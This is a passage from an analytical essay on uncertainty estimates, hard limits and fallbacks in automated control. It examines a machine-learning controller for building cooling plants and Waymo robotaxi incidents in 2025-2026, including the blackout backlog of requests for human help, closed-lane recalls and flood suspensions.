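Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44°F on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5°F, adding it to the average gives 44.5°F and the settings pass. With a standard deviation of 1.5°F, the total is 45.5°F and they fail. Even so, if the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, settings that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. Luo and colleagues accepted this because small violations of these limits are tolerable.

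The program also penalises a combination of settings when the networks' predictions of its energy use differ. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead favours settings for which the predictions differ, provided they pass all the limits, which lets it try unfamiliar settings. If no settings pass, it returns control to the building's ordinary rules.

Both protections had problems. The ordinary rules had kept many settings constant, so the recordings contained little evidence of what changing them would do. Early networks learned to ignore the settings and still predicted the recorded measurements well. Ten networks that all ignore a setting will agree about the effect of changing it, even where data are missing. Luo and colleagues do not report how much their networks disagreed in such cases.

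They found the fault by checking the networks against facts about the plant. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a low cooling load, but less at a high load. They corrected the fault partly by selecting the inputs more carefully and partly by training only on data from the program's own operation. They discarded about ten times as much data collected under the ordinary rules because the smaller set had far more variety.

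The hard limits failed in a different way. Building managers had never needed to write down every limit precisely, and some of the limits conflicted, leaving the program with no permitted settings. In other cases, the ordinary rules produced settings that the program would also have chosen if its limits had allowed them. The engineers had to relax some limits. A limit also depends on the accuracy of its sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the main pipe, so a setting of 47°F delivered water at 45°F.

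In three-month tests, the program and the ordinary rules controlled each plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the 24 measured limits about as often as the ordinary rules did.

The program achieved these energy savings by finding better settings, such as by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less. The uncertainty estimate and the hard limits mostly ruled settings out, so they were not the source of the savings. They may have prevented bad decisions, but measuring that would require running the program with one protection removed, and the tests were too short for this.

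*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from commercial buildings as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Cooling is also a favourable case for the argument. Temperatures change slowly, operators know the numerical values of most limits, and the fallback had already been running the plant before the program was installed. Each plant also has its own fallback, so a hundred plants could switch to their fallbacks at once without interfering with one another.

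### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes fall back on asking a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the cars park, then returned them to their depots in groups.

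In a hypothetical fleet, 100 cars share two helpers, each of whom takes about a minute to answer a request. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every 200 minutes of driving, so the fleet sends one every two minutes. If the requests arrive at random, about nine in ten get an immediate answer and the average wait is four seconds.

Suppose that during a blackout each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. The fleet at first sends five requests a minute, but the helpers can answer only two. The queue grows by three cars a minute, then more slowly, because stopped cars send no further requests. It levels off when only 40 cars are moving, since they send two requests a minute. The other 60 are stopped in the street. A tenfold rise in requests per minute of driving has increased the wait from four seconds to about 30 minutes.

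A blackout gives every car in this example the same reason to request help at the same time. The company could easily believe that it had plenty of helpers, because two can answer 120 requests an hour and the fleet would send about 30, and hardly ever more than 50, if the requests had unrelated causes. Similarly, Waymo's confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

Six helpers could keep up with the requests during the blackout in this example, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Halving the number of requests would leave 20 cars stopped for ten minutes each instead of 60 stopped for 30. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". But with fewer requests, a person is less likely to catch the mistake when the software misjudges a junction.

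A more sensitive uncertainty estimate would have made the backlog worse. Many of the confirmation requests may also have been unnecessary, since the software already had a rule for dark signals, but Waymo's account doesn't include how many the helpers approved. The theorems on asking for help don't cover such backlogs because they assume a mentor who always answers in time.

The cars' behaviour while they waited mattered as much as the delay. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, has arguably not reached a safe state. He has pushed for a minimum standard for the condition in which a driverless car may come to rest. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste the helpers' time, because a car at the back of a jam can't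 move until the car in front has its answer.

### Cars that drove on

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly kept going when they should have stopped. The best evidence comes from the reports Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when recalling its software.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo updated the software in June to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. The new software also slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, which is the kind of response to uncertainty that the argument recommends.

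All the cars had the update by 29 June, but the problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Three cars entered a single closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). At about the same time, a Waymo car caught up with a police "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The car drove onto the shoulder to get past, and the police had to block it.

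Waymo filed two more recalls in November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other, which followed a collision, concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view.

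For the fifth premise, it matters whether the software failed to recognise these situations or recognised them and responded badly. The table compares the public explanations.

| Event in 2026 | Published explanation | Did the software fail to recognise the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramp closures, April | The cars did not recognise the closure signs | Yes |
| Flooded road, 20 April | The car detected the water and slowed down but did not stop | No |
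| Bay Area construction, 18 May | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Possibly |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November | "Unusual circumstances" | Possibly |
| Police traffic break, November | None | Possibly |
| Hidden police officer | The car obeyed the officer before losing sight of them | Not at first |

The Phoenix closures are the clearest case of a silent error, because the cars missed the signs and no other warning stopped them from entering. But Waymo has not published how often such signs appeared in its training data, so the software may have handled a familiar situation badly.

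In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, then continued at a lower speed. The software had already detected the danger, so it needed a better response rather than a better detector.

The hidden officer poses a problem for monitors that examine only the current image. Once the officer is out of view, the camera may show an ordinary junction that would look familiar, so the software has to retain the officer's earlier instruction to stop.

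A system can fail repeatedly even in a familiar situation. In November, NHTSA began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Stopped school buses are routine on American roads, and engineers can write the rule for them in advance.

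These cases also show that a hard limit can replace an uncertainty estimate only where the machine can reliably measure what the limit refers to. If a cooling plant must never let its water exceed 45°F, a thermometer can measure the temperature directly. A car with an equally strict rule against entering closed lanes has to infer from cones, signs and parked trucks that a lane is closed. If it fails to do so, the rule has no effect.

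None of the published explanations includes the software's confidence at the time. When a car drove between the cones, its software may have estimated high uncertainty but had its threshold set too high, which a lower threshold would fix. It may instead have shown no sign of uncertainty, in which case it would need a different estimate. The explanations also omit how many closures the cars handled correctly, so it is unclear whether the eleven failures came from 100 closures, which would make them common, or from 100,000, which would make them rare.

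### Restricting where and when the cars drive

After most of these incidents, Waymo or a regulator kept the cars out of the conditions that had caused trouble. On the day of the April flood, Waymo used weather information and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again in May, then resumed it on 25 June.

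The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

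A ban of this kind needs no uncertainty estimate, and it prevents every incident in a closed freeway lane as long as the cars follow it. But it prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone well, too. A car may also have to break the ban to follow police directions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if police redirect a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

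Weather restrictions are harder to apply because someone has to predict the weather. In May, Waymo suspended service in six cities after its cars drove on flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). In Atlanta, one car stood in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had started before the weather service sent a flash flood advisory (*waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The company did not answer a question about flooding from a burst water main, which no forecast would predict. Pulling over is the standard fallback for a driverless car, but one passenger told the paper that her taxi first got stuck when it pulled over for safety into a flooded church parking lot.

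On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. A Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, avoiding the April mistake of driving on. But this fallback blocked one of the few lanes that traffic could still use, as Barmann reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Waymo had been tracking the storm and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

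Five days later, with more heavy rain and unusually high tides on the way, Waymo agreed to stop service in San Francisco before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Stopping early avoids both kinds of mistake, because a car in its depot can't drive into a flood or block a lane, and it also avoids the queue for human help. However, riders lose a day of service, even on streets that stay dry.

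### Low crash rates with gaps in coverage

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than this list of failures suggests. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The accuracy of that figure depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison faced similar roads, traffic and weather, but even a considerably smaller reduction would prevent many injuries.

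A robotaxi fleet can have a low average crash rate and still perform very poorly in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and the fleet has one. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed lane, and that the robotaxis are 100 times as dangerous there as human drivers are on average. Over 100 million miles, the robotaxis would drive 1,000 miles in closed lanes and have about 0.02 serious crashes there. Eliminating those crashes would reduce the fleet's total by only about 2%, far too little to notice in the crash statistics.

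Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in October and November. But construction workers are most at risk in a closed lane, and eleven incidents without an injury are too few to rule out a substantial risk to them. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, the chance of an injury per incident could still be about 27%. Deaths are rarer than injuries, so even comparing the fleet's overall death rate with that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles.

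Crash rates also leave out some of the harm from an overcautious fallback. A car that waits in a junction for 20 minutes may delay an ambulance without causing a crash. A company that judged its fallback only by crashes would have no reason to shorten the queue for human help.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty estimates, because the two differ in many ways. The cars don't drink or get tired, they have sensors on all sides, and they stay off the road in some conditions. A test of the uncertainty estimate would need a second fleet with the same cars, routes and software but without the estimate, and no such fleet exists. The cooling experiments came closer by alternating two controllers on the same equipment, but they also compared whole systems.

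Waymo could learn from its existing logs without putting anyone at risk. For each freeway closure its cars encountered in October, engineers could look up whatever confidence measure the software computed in the last few seconds before the cones. If confidence was usually lower in the cars that drove in than in those that stayed out, a stricter threshold might have prevented some of the incidents, and engineers could count from the logs how many extra requests for help it would have caused. If confidence was equally high in both groups, no threshold on that measure would have helped.
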